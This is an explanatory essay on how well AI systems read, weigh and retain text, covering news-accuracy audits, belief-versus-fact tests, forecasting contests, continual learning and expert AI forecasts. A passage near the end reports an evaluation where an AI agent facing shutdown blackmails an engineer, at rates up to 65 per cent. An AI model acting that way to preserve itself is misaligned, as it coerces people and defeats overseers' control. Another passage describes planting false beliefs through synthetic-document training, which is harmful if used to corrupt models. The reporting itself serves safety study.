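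Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25 per cent. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, Gemini contributed 18 of the 31 percentage points, and the other three averaged about 17 per cent. Since the four assistants did the same job with such different results, much of the problem was probably in how Gemini found and cited sources in 2025, rather than in anything common to all language models.

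One answer in five had a major problem with accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after he had died and the cardinals had elected Leo XIV. Sources are harder to weigh against each other when their dates differ. A model's weights retain something of twelve years of articles about Pope Francis, while a search might turn up only a handful about his successor, so counting reports would overwhelmingly favour Francis. A reader who knows how popes succeed one another needs only one trustworthy report of an election to set aside all the older articles, which were true when people wrote them but are now out of date.

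The EBU and BBC found that assistants had improved in some areas since the earlier study but were still not a reliable way to get the news. That was a fair judgement of the products they tested, but all four companies have since replaced the underlying models, so the 2025 percentages can't be applied to the assistants of late 2026.

### Telling belief from fact

If Mary knows that a bridge is closed, then it is closed, but if she only believes it, her belief is at most evidence that it is. Tracking this difference is part of judging whether what a text says is true, because much writing reports what other people think.

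*Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a test of this ability called KaBLE, with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks. Some questions ask whether a statement is true, and others ask what the user, or a third person called James or Mary, believes or knows. Each task has a version with true statements and a version with false ones. In one task, a user might say he believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and then ask whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, but models often replied that the wall isn't visible from the Moon.

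Mirac Suzgun and colleagues published results for 24 models in 2025. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the user's own beliefs was 98.2 per cent when the beliefs were true and 64.4 per cent when they were false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. It was one of the most consistent models in the Potemkin study, so being consistent about concepts evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will answer these questions correctly.

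The models did much better when the false belief was somebody else's. The newer ones scored about 95 per cent on a third person's false beliefs, but only 62.6 per cent on the user's. A system that did not understand that people can believe false things should have failed at both. It seems more likely that the models could tell what the user believed but treated the question as a request to check the facts. Developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and R1's very low score would make sense if it had learned to do this especially well.

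*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested 18 different verbs, because KaBLE's belief questions all used "believe". It also compared instructions that required, allowed or forbade the model to check the claim. Its main conclusion is that performance depends on the phrasing. If so, KaBLE is better evidence of a bad conversational habit than of an inability to separate belief from fact. The habit can still do harm, for example when a doctor needs to know what a patient thinks is wrong with him, even if the patient is mistaken.

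### Forecasting contests

AI systems have done far better at predicting current events, a task that depends heavily on weighing sources. Forecasting contests use questions such as who will win the next election in Nepal. A model can't have memorised the answer because the event hasn't happened yet. A forecaster has to find recent reports, work out which are out of date, and decide how much weight to give each.

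The scoring heavily penalises mistakes about sources. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs several of these contests, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, much like the loss in pretraining. For the claim with ten copied reports behind it, a forecaster who mistakes the copies for independent reports and says 99.98 per cent loses about 12.7 bits if the claim is false, as it is three times in four. A forecaster who says 25 per cent loses only 0.4 bits then.

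In the Metaculus Cup, people and AI systems forecast the answers to about fifty questions a season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, an AI system called laertes was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AI systems finished first and second in September. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that no AI had won the cup before.

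Fifty questions leave a lot of room for luck, and with enough entrants somebody will do well by chance. A comparison of teams is steadier evidence. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs that make forecasts using language models. The bots' average score per question, relative to the professionals', has changed as follows:

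| Period | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

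The bots also did worse in large teams. A team of all 274 scored −12.08. Most of the drop probably came from the many weak forecasters in the larger team. But if many of the bots run on the same few language models and read the same news, they will also share mistakes, so adding another bot may add little new information, much like adding another copy of a report.

De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks that they are close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 from its own benchmark. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting tournaments.)

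Part of that benchmark may not measure the weighing of evidence. It includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives each forecaster the current market price. That price is already a good estimate, and a forecaster can copy it without judging any sources. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions had scored worse than they would have by copying the price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly beaten it. The two that came closest were the superforecasters' median forecast and an AI system, so people and machines look alike on these questions partly because neither adds much to the price.

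Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly argues that an AI tied to market prices will move whenever the market does. It gives the example of a forecast about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, that superforecasters barely changed in response to news containing no real signal from the bank. They turned out to be right. In its client work, the company has not found language models equal to its superforecasters, but it admits that the sample is small, and its business is selling human forecasts. It also cites Metaculus's professionals as leading the models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which was true in mid-2025 but doesn't match either of the 2026 results.

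The forecasting contests are still the best evidence that AI systems can weigh conflicting and dated reports about as well as skilled people, and they are more recent than most of the failures. But the contests and the failures involve somewhat different systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the leading AI forecasters are usually specialised systems in which start-ups have built extra software around a model, and estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. A specialised forecaster can also spend a long time on one question, while somebody who asks a chatbot about itchy eyes expects a reply in seconds.

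The questions also differ in how many sources cover them and how easily errors are found. Hundreds of reports from rival newsrooms cover an election, so one bad source does limited damage, and after the results developers can see where their system went wrong and adjust it. The only sources for a made-up disease are its inventor's papers, and most people who ask a chatbot about their eyes never find out whether the answer was right.

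## Can AI systems keep and use what they read?

A language model can work out what a report means, judge sensibly how far to trust it, and retain nothing of it once the exchange ends. Many researchers now see this as the main obstacle to machines that learn by reading. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, call long-term memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching a well-educated adult across the range of mental abilities. They took ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and gave each ten points. Some of the scores were:

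| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Total for all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks on the reading tests and none on the tests of storing new information, which include retelling the gist of a story after a delay and continuing to apply a user's corrections over time. On the retrieval tests, which cover knowledge already in the weights, both models got none of the four points for not making things up.

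These scores are now dated. The website where Hendrycks and colleagues publish the results lists only these two models. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it work as an agent. Such software can save notes and feed them back to the model, so whether the memory score is still zero depends partly on whether notes count as memory.

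### Two places to put a fact

Suppose that zorvathine is a metal that melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, used this and other invented facts, which a model could not know from pretraining. When they put the relevant fact in the prompt of a small model from the Qwen3 family, it got 91 per cent of their questions right, against 4 per cent without the fact. Some questions went well beyond the wording. One asked whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. (It would melt, because liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C, which the model has to know already.)

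Somebody has to fine-tune the model on the fact to make it last beyond one conversation, and this can damage what the model already knew. A network stores all its knowledge in the same weights, and training on zorvathine corrects only errors about zorvathine. If an adjustment also spoils an answer about copper, nothing in the procedure detects it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Pretraining suffers less from it because each subject keeps recurring in the mixture of text. *DYNA* (2026) lists remedies that include mixing old examples with the new ones and penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

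O'Neill and colleagues measured the forgetting by training the model on twenty invented facts, one after another. In one version they repeated each fact in two fixed formats. In the other they used 24 varied examples of it, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences. After the twentieth fact, they asked about the first nineteen. The model trained on repeated statements answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly, and the model trained on varied examples answered 46 per cent. (The 91 per cent for facts in the prompt comes from more lenient marking, which also accepted answers that stated the fact without answering the question, so the real gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.)

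Whether the model retained a fact depended on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it. Oddly, how they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. The model still answered about 46 per cent of questions on the original fact after learning ten later facts from varied examples, but only about 8 per cent after learning ten from repeated statements.

Forgetting was also less complete than the answers suggested. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact it had once learned. Yet in the typical case, the probability it gave to the original sentence had kept 69 per cent of its increase from training, measured on a logarithmic scale. Part of what the model had learned was still in its weights, but the model could no longer use it to answer.

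### The reversal curse

A fact in the weights can be hard to use even if no later training overwrites it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up statements about celebrities, with thirty paraphrases of each. After training on sentences like "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model named the person from the description 96.7 per cent of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, it almost never did, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same data.

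The way prediction works explains why this can happen. If the text is "A is B", training raises the probability of B given A. It never asks the network for A given B, because A has already gone by. A reasoner with one consistent set of probabilities could get the second from the first by Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B)

Nothing in training forces a network to be consistent in this way.

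Berglund and colleagues found signs of the same problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 per cent of the celebrities they asked about, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it could identify the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which sentences GPT-4 had trained on, and the company may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. But Llama models without that kind of training showed the same pattern.

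The name "reversal curse" can be slightly misleading. "A dog is an animal" doesn't imply that an animal is a dog, and a model that reversed every sentence would perform worse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a relation with a proper inverse, such as parent and child. The curse also doesn't occur when "A is B" is in the model's context window, because the model can then work out that B is A.

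Training on both word orders mostly solves the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also found that seeing both orders largely removed the failures, and attributed the failures to word order rather than an inability to understand inverse relations.

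*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, April 2026) reported that models given ordinary next-token training still scored near zero on reversed facts, even though many other facts in the training data appeared in both orders. Training models to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence raised the score on facts about fictional celebrities to 45 per cent for a Gemma model and 86 per cent for BERT. The score went back to zero if the researchers never hid the first-named person or thing.

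The models' internal activity for each fact was also far from their activity for its reverse, as if they had stored two separate facts. So the remedy fixes the answers without giving the model a single piece of knowledge that it can use in both directions. All the models were small. The largest models have probably seen most well-known facts in both orders, so the curse should matter most for rare facts, such as the contents of a company's own files.

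### Using a fact as a step

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studies a related failure. A model that learns by fine-tuning that a woman has become a citizen of Japan can name her country, but when asked for her country's head of state, it often names that of her old country or just answers "Japan".

Across three models, fine-tuning taught the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time, and the models already knew 86 to 91 per cent of the facts needed for the second step. If they combined the two perfectly, they should have been right about

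0.97 × 0.86 ≈ 83 per cent of the time

or better. They were right about 30 per cent of the time. With facts from pretraining they managed a little over half, so older knowledge is easier to combine but still far from reliable. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap of this kind across earlier research.

Shi traced the failure to where fine-tuning stores the fact. A network finds the second fact from its middle-layer representation of "her country". Fine-tuning mostly changes later processing, so the model outputs "Japan" while its middle layers still represent the old country. When Shi replaced that representation with each model's own representation of Japan, the models did much better.

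He then added this to the training, pulling the representation of "her country" towards that of "Japan". Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than on questions about what the models originally knew. But one of the models kept only 66 per cent of its correct answers about the same kind of fact for other people and things. That was better than the 42 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but still a lot to lose for learning so little.

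These tests required an immediate answer. A model that first writes "she is a citizen of Japan" can look up the head of state as a separate step, so the failure is less serious in practice. The failure is still a problem when the first fact matters but nothing prompts the model to write it down.

### Joining facts from separate documents

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of short documents giving the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One distance puts the place somewhere on a circle around the known city, a second usually leaves two possible points, and a third determines which is correct. No single document revealed that City 50337 was Paris, and the researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres so that a nearby city could not reveal the answer.

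The model could nevertheless identify the city as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did this without writing out any reasoning or having any of the distances in its context window. In other tests, models trained only on the results of coin flips could say whether a coin was biased. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often define it and run it backwards. Reversal is much easier here than with celebrities, presumably because you can work out how to undo a rule such as "add 14" from the rule itself, but can't work out a composer's name from the title of a piece.

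Machine-reading researchers at the University of Washington wanted this kind of inference when they imagined a program joining separate sentences about kale, calcium and bones. The result also shows that training can sometimes do more than a prompt, since GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the documents in its context window. However, they had chosen the tasks to show what training could do, and they did not let the model reason in steps. The training took about 5,000 documents for each city, and the ability was still unreliable, especially in the weaker model.

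### What thousands of synthetic documents can teach

If a model learns a fact badly from a few sentences, one solution is to train it on many documents that treat the fact as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds facts it learns this way. For each false fact they tested, they had a language model write about 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated it as true. They mixed these with as many ordinary web pages and fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture.

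One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the right temperature is about 350. Besides asking for the temperature, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on documents containing the planted facts generally used them in tasks like these. They also mostly kept to them when told that their training had included something false, or when another model argued against them. Using probes, the researchers found that the models represented many of the planted facts much as they represented true ones.

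The researchers also tried stating each false fact in the prompt. Models used it readily, but often gave it up when challenged. Facts that contradicted basic science were fragile even after training. A model that had been taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

So a network can learn something from documents and apply it to subjects far from the original one. But the experiment gives only mixed support for lasting memory, because a model that learns this firmly, like a cook who defends 450 °F against every objection, will also keep the mistakes of its sources.

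Anthropic has used the same technique to change how its models behave. In one of its tests, an AI agent in a fictional company discovers that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and could blackmail him over it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained an experimental version of Claude on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

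The models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. Models learned the constitution's content better from the documents than from the same material rewritten as conversations, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Explanations made the training much more effective. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent after training on about 10,000 conversations in which the AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests. It fell to about 3 per cent when the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could learn different values from identical later training, depending on which statement of principles they had read about beforehand.

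This is good evidence that reading can affect a model's behaviour in situations the text never described. But the situations were artificial, and Anthropic was testing its own models. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they did not fully treat the documents as a description of themselves. The method also needs an enormous amount of text. The stories alone came to about 30 million tokens, whereas a new employee might read a code of conduct once.

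### Long contexts, retrieval and notes

Most working systems avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. The simplest way is to put everything in the context window. *AMA-Bench* (2026) cites a limit of 400,000 tokens for the GPT-5 models, or roughly 300,000 words. But the model has to process all of it again in each new conversation, and *When Thoughts Meet Facts* (2025) points out that a larger window doesn't guarantee that the model will combine the right passages.

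With retrieval, software stores the documents, searches them when a question comes in, and gives the model only what seems relevant. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compared retrieval with loading every fact into the context window, using 500 facts about drugs and questions that required finding one fact in order to look up another. The model answered 6 of 19 questions correctly with all 500 facts loaded, 15 when software retrieved the facts needed for each step, and none without the facts. The test was tiny, but the difference between the two approaches is large.

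A system can also write notes for itself. An agent working on a project might record its decisions and mistakes in a file, then load the file the next day. Unlike retrieval from a library, notes can preserve what the system worked out as well as what it read, although a bad summary may leave out details that matter later.

### Continual-learning methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods for teaching a model new things over time, using the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, leave the weights alone and keep improving the instructions or advice in the prompt. Others fine-tune the model, including SDFT, which keeps it close to its earlier version, and GRPO, which uses reinforcement learning. Two more compress material into small additional components or temporarily change the weights.

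In one experiment, a model had to learn to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, and then to answer questions about biology. GEPA improved the finance score by almost 40 per cent but lost nearly all that gain after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

The results were very different when the facts changed. The researchers used four monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, to test the model on both changed and unchanged facts. GEPA did best on the changed facts but scored only 0.24 out of 1, and its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on the unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. The restraint that had protected its skills made it harder to replace outdated facts. GRPO made the largest single gain among the methods that change the weights,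 6.2 points, without the same damage, but it did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was noisy.

The researchers concluded that prompts alone are insufficient in most settings and that no method is best everywhere. The first conclusion is less secure. None of the eight methods searched a library of saved documents, so the study is weak evidence against retrieval, the obvious way to handle a changed Wikipedia page. Notes also helped in the study's most realistic test, a series of linked tasks in an email program, where ACE raised a larger model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent.

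In a November 2026 paper, Jiajun Fan and others went further and had a model edit its own weights. According to Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, a 27-billion-parameter model examined its failures on mathematics problems, found an internal pattern associated with running out of space before finishing, and weakened it. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 problems. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks the paper may come to be seen as a turning point, and quotes its claim that the separation of training from use is "a limit of our tools, not a property of intelligence". The experiment supports that claim only in part, because the model weakened a harmful pattern it already had, which is much easier than adding the contents of one book without losing those of others.

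### Does it have to be in the weights?

Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", meaning that strength in one area hides weakness in another. They compare a model without long-term memory to someone with amnesia, who has to relearn the situation each time. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, writes that models use these techniques "to fake persistence", and doubts that a system that can't retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results so that strong abilities can't make up for very weak ones, which makes the zero for storage count for much more.

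"Fake" seems too strong for many uses. If an assistant saves a note that a client is allergic to nuts and uses it when planning a dinner next month, the client is just as safe as if the fact were in the weights. Notes are often better because they keep the exact wording, source and date, which a network can lose when it learns a claim, and because anybody can correct them without disturbing the rest. Current methods of writing single facts into weights are so poor that a company would be unwise to rely on them for its price list.

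Notes work less well when nothing in a question points to the right one. Suppose an engineering assistant reads that a certain valve corrodes in salt air and saves the report. Six months later, somebody asks it to plan a pumping station on the coast but doesn't mention valves. A search for pumping stations may miss the report, while an engineer who had learned about the corrosion would probably remember it. The model trained on the false cake temperature made this kind of connection when estimating a bakery's costs, but it had learned from tens of thousands of documents. Simply fine-tuning a model on the valve report might let it repeat the fact but not use it in the plan.

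The claim that only a change in the weights counts as learning is therefore hard to defend as a definition. If understanding a text includes using it beyond its wording, it matters whether the system can use the text later, not where it stores it. The claim is more plausible as a prediction about what better systems will need, particularly for skills and for patterns spread over more documents than would fit in a prompt. An examiner could compare storing a text with training on it by adding a delay to Russell's textbook test. One copy of a model would keep a new textbook in a searchable store, and another would be trained on it. A month later, both would face problems that depended on the book but used none of its vocabulary, along with questions about what they knew before.

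## How past forecasts about machine comprehension turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both forecasts implicitly covered reading, since so much human work consists of reading something and acting on it. In 1985, when Simon's twenty years ended, programs that followed stories still needed somebody to write a script for each kind of situation.

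People remember these forecasts because they failed so badly, which makes them a poor guide to how accurate forecasters usually are. In the same decade, Bar-Hillel erred just as confidently in the other direction, arguing that machines could never have the knowledge that good translation requires. A fair test needs a large set of forecasts collected before the answers were known. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has built up such a set by surveying AI researchers.

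### How the researchers were asked

Earlier surveys focused on human-level AI. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Müller asked experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The experts gave a 50 per cent chance of this by some time between 2040 and 2050, as reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Bostrom and Müller also wrote to the hundred most cited researchers asking for a reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", to encourage responses from people who, like Russell, would rather not give a date.

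Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a school essay. In 2016 they wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 replied. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, even if no laboratory chose to. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible, while others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years.

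The researchers fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to each person's three answers, showing the probability that person gave to the task being feasible by year *t*. They then averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50 per cent, which need not be a year that any respondent expected. If half the respondents were sure that a task was two years away and the other half were sure it was forty, the average would stay at 50 per cent for 38 years.

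Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778 from six publications and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 results, and a fuller journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues appeared under the same title in October 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a similar survey from 2019, between Grace's first two waves, in which respondents gave human-level AI a 50 per cent chance by 2060. Grace also ran a 2024 wave. In July 2025 she wrote in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that its results should be out soon, but they do not seem to have appeared.

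Most respondents were experts in AI but not in forecasting it. In the 2023 wave, fewer than 8 per cent said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive.

### Six tasks that depend on comprehension

Scott Alexander, a writer who follows forecasting, checked the 2016 and 2022 forecasts with the help of three judges. The table combines the dates Alexander used in *Through a Glass Darkly* with those Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Alexander took the median answer of people who had named a year, while Grace and colleagues averaged the curves from both kinds of question, which usually gives a later date.

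| Task | 2016 forecast (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 forecast (Alexander) | 2022 forecast (Alexander) | Year done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 2027 | Disputed; not by early 2023, according to both scorers |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022, disputable |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, disputable |
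| Give good answers to questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023; not by February, according to Levermore |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |

The 2016 panel impressed Alexander. Of the 32 tasks, he found that six happened earlier than the median forecast and six happened later or were overdue. He also found the forecast for essays exactly right, but that is true only of the median answer, while the date that Grace and colleagues published was about three years too late.

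Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities, scored the same forecasts in February 2023. He used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The panel scored 0.21, while a forecaster who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The panel would have scored worse if it had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to happen 1.5 times as fast.

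This is a respectable result, but most of it comes from getting the overall pace right. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened, and estimated that the panel had expected about nine. Somebody who knew only that ten would happen, and gave every task the same probability of 31 per cent, would have scored

(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.215

The panel's distinctions between tasks were better than random ones, since shuffling its forecasts among the tasks worsened the score to 0.31, but they were hardly better than making no distinctions. Levermore's method rounded many probabilities down, so the panel may deserve a slightly better score. He found that AI had progressed faster than the panel expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, the panel had expected machines to beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, and to fold laundry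 as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. Neither had happened when he and Alexander checked.

### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did far worse. By Alexander's count, machines achieved nine tasks earlier than the panel's median dates and none later, although few of those dates had passed. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of being achieved so early.

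Some of the tasks in the 2022 survey had already been done. The panel expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series champion, in 2019. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done. But the panel also put some tasks between four and ten years away that, in the judges' view, ChatGPT was the first to do when it came out about four months after the survey closed. That assumption can't explain these forecasts, because no machine had done the tasks when the panel answered.

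Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. He compares this with Platt's Law, a joke that human-level AI is always thirty years off. If respondents in 2022 had given the same numbers of years as in 2016, every date would have moved six years later. The typical date moved three years, halfway between that and no change. The six tasks in the table moved about four years on average, so on comprehension the panel came closer to repeating its earlier numbers of years than to keeping its earlier dates.

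A reader of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a forum copy of Levermore's analysis, concluded that the experts "only did okay last time by luck/coincidence". That may be right, but the judges were also rather generous to ChatGPT. Grace's wording required a system to answer *any* easily searched question better than an expert with internet access. The first ChatGPT could not search the web and often invented facts. In 2025, the EBU and BBC still found AI assistants unreliable on the news. On a strict reading, machines may have managed the two factual-question tasks only recently, if at all, which would make the 2022 panel's date of about 2027 look sensible.

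The wording for games was much easier to satisfy because an explanation only had to *feel* concise and complete to a layman. A plausible story about the moves would pass even if it was unrelated to how the program chose them.

The 2023 panel expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, OpenAI released its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. The panel's forecast was for a solution without further human input, and most of the results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from a single prompt. However one reads the wording, the 27-year forecast was wrong by more than twenty years.

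### How rewording moved the date by decades

Grace's team asked about human-level AI in two ways. One group of respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The two dates should be close together, but they never have been:

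| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in North America expected machines to be able to do every task in 74 years, but the job of an AI researcher only in about 124 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider particular jobs, such as lorry driver and surgeon, and name one likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" did not, such as working with one's hands. Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were instructed to ignore this. Only in the version about tasks were they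 instructed to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Forecasts also differed greatly depending on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, people asked to name the year with a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 averages the two groups, and nobody knows which way of asking gives better forecasts.

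For a third forecast, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human ability their area of AI had covered since they joined it, and Grace and colleagues projected that rate forward. The typical projection reached human level in 19 years, far closer to the answer about tasks than to the one about occupations.

The forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between. The change is more informative than either date, because the wording stayed the same and researchers from the two original conferences held much the same views as those from the four new ones. But replacing "task" with "occupation" and adding a few questions about jobs made a much larger difference, 69 years.

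Forecast dates for general AI can also swing when the question stays the same. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about when a system will be able to pass an American college entrance test, interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game, among other things. According to Alexander, the forecast fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped again in April 2022, when Google described a larger language model called PaLM. Neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 moved it much. Some users said they changed their minds because PaLM confirmed that bigger models would keep improving, but most of them had already seen that trend in GPT-3.

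### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid much of this trouble because the forecaster has to predict a number. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on several benchmarks. One was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. The forecasters expected the best score to be 57.1 per cent by the end of June 2022, but it was 67.5 per cent.

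Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected a score of 12.7 per cent, and the best model got 50.3. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers could withstand small, deliberate distortions.

MMLU measures understanding less well than its name suggests. It uses the multiple-choice format that Russell ruled out for his chemistry exam, and a model can answer many of its questions by recalling facts. The contest therefore shows that forecasters underestimated how well models would score on the test, which is only indirect evidence that they underestimated machine comprehension.

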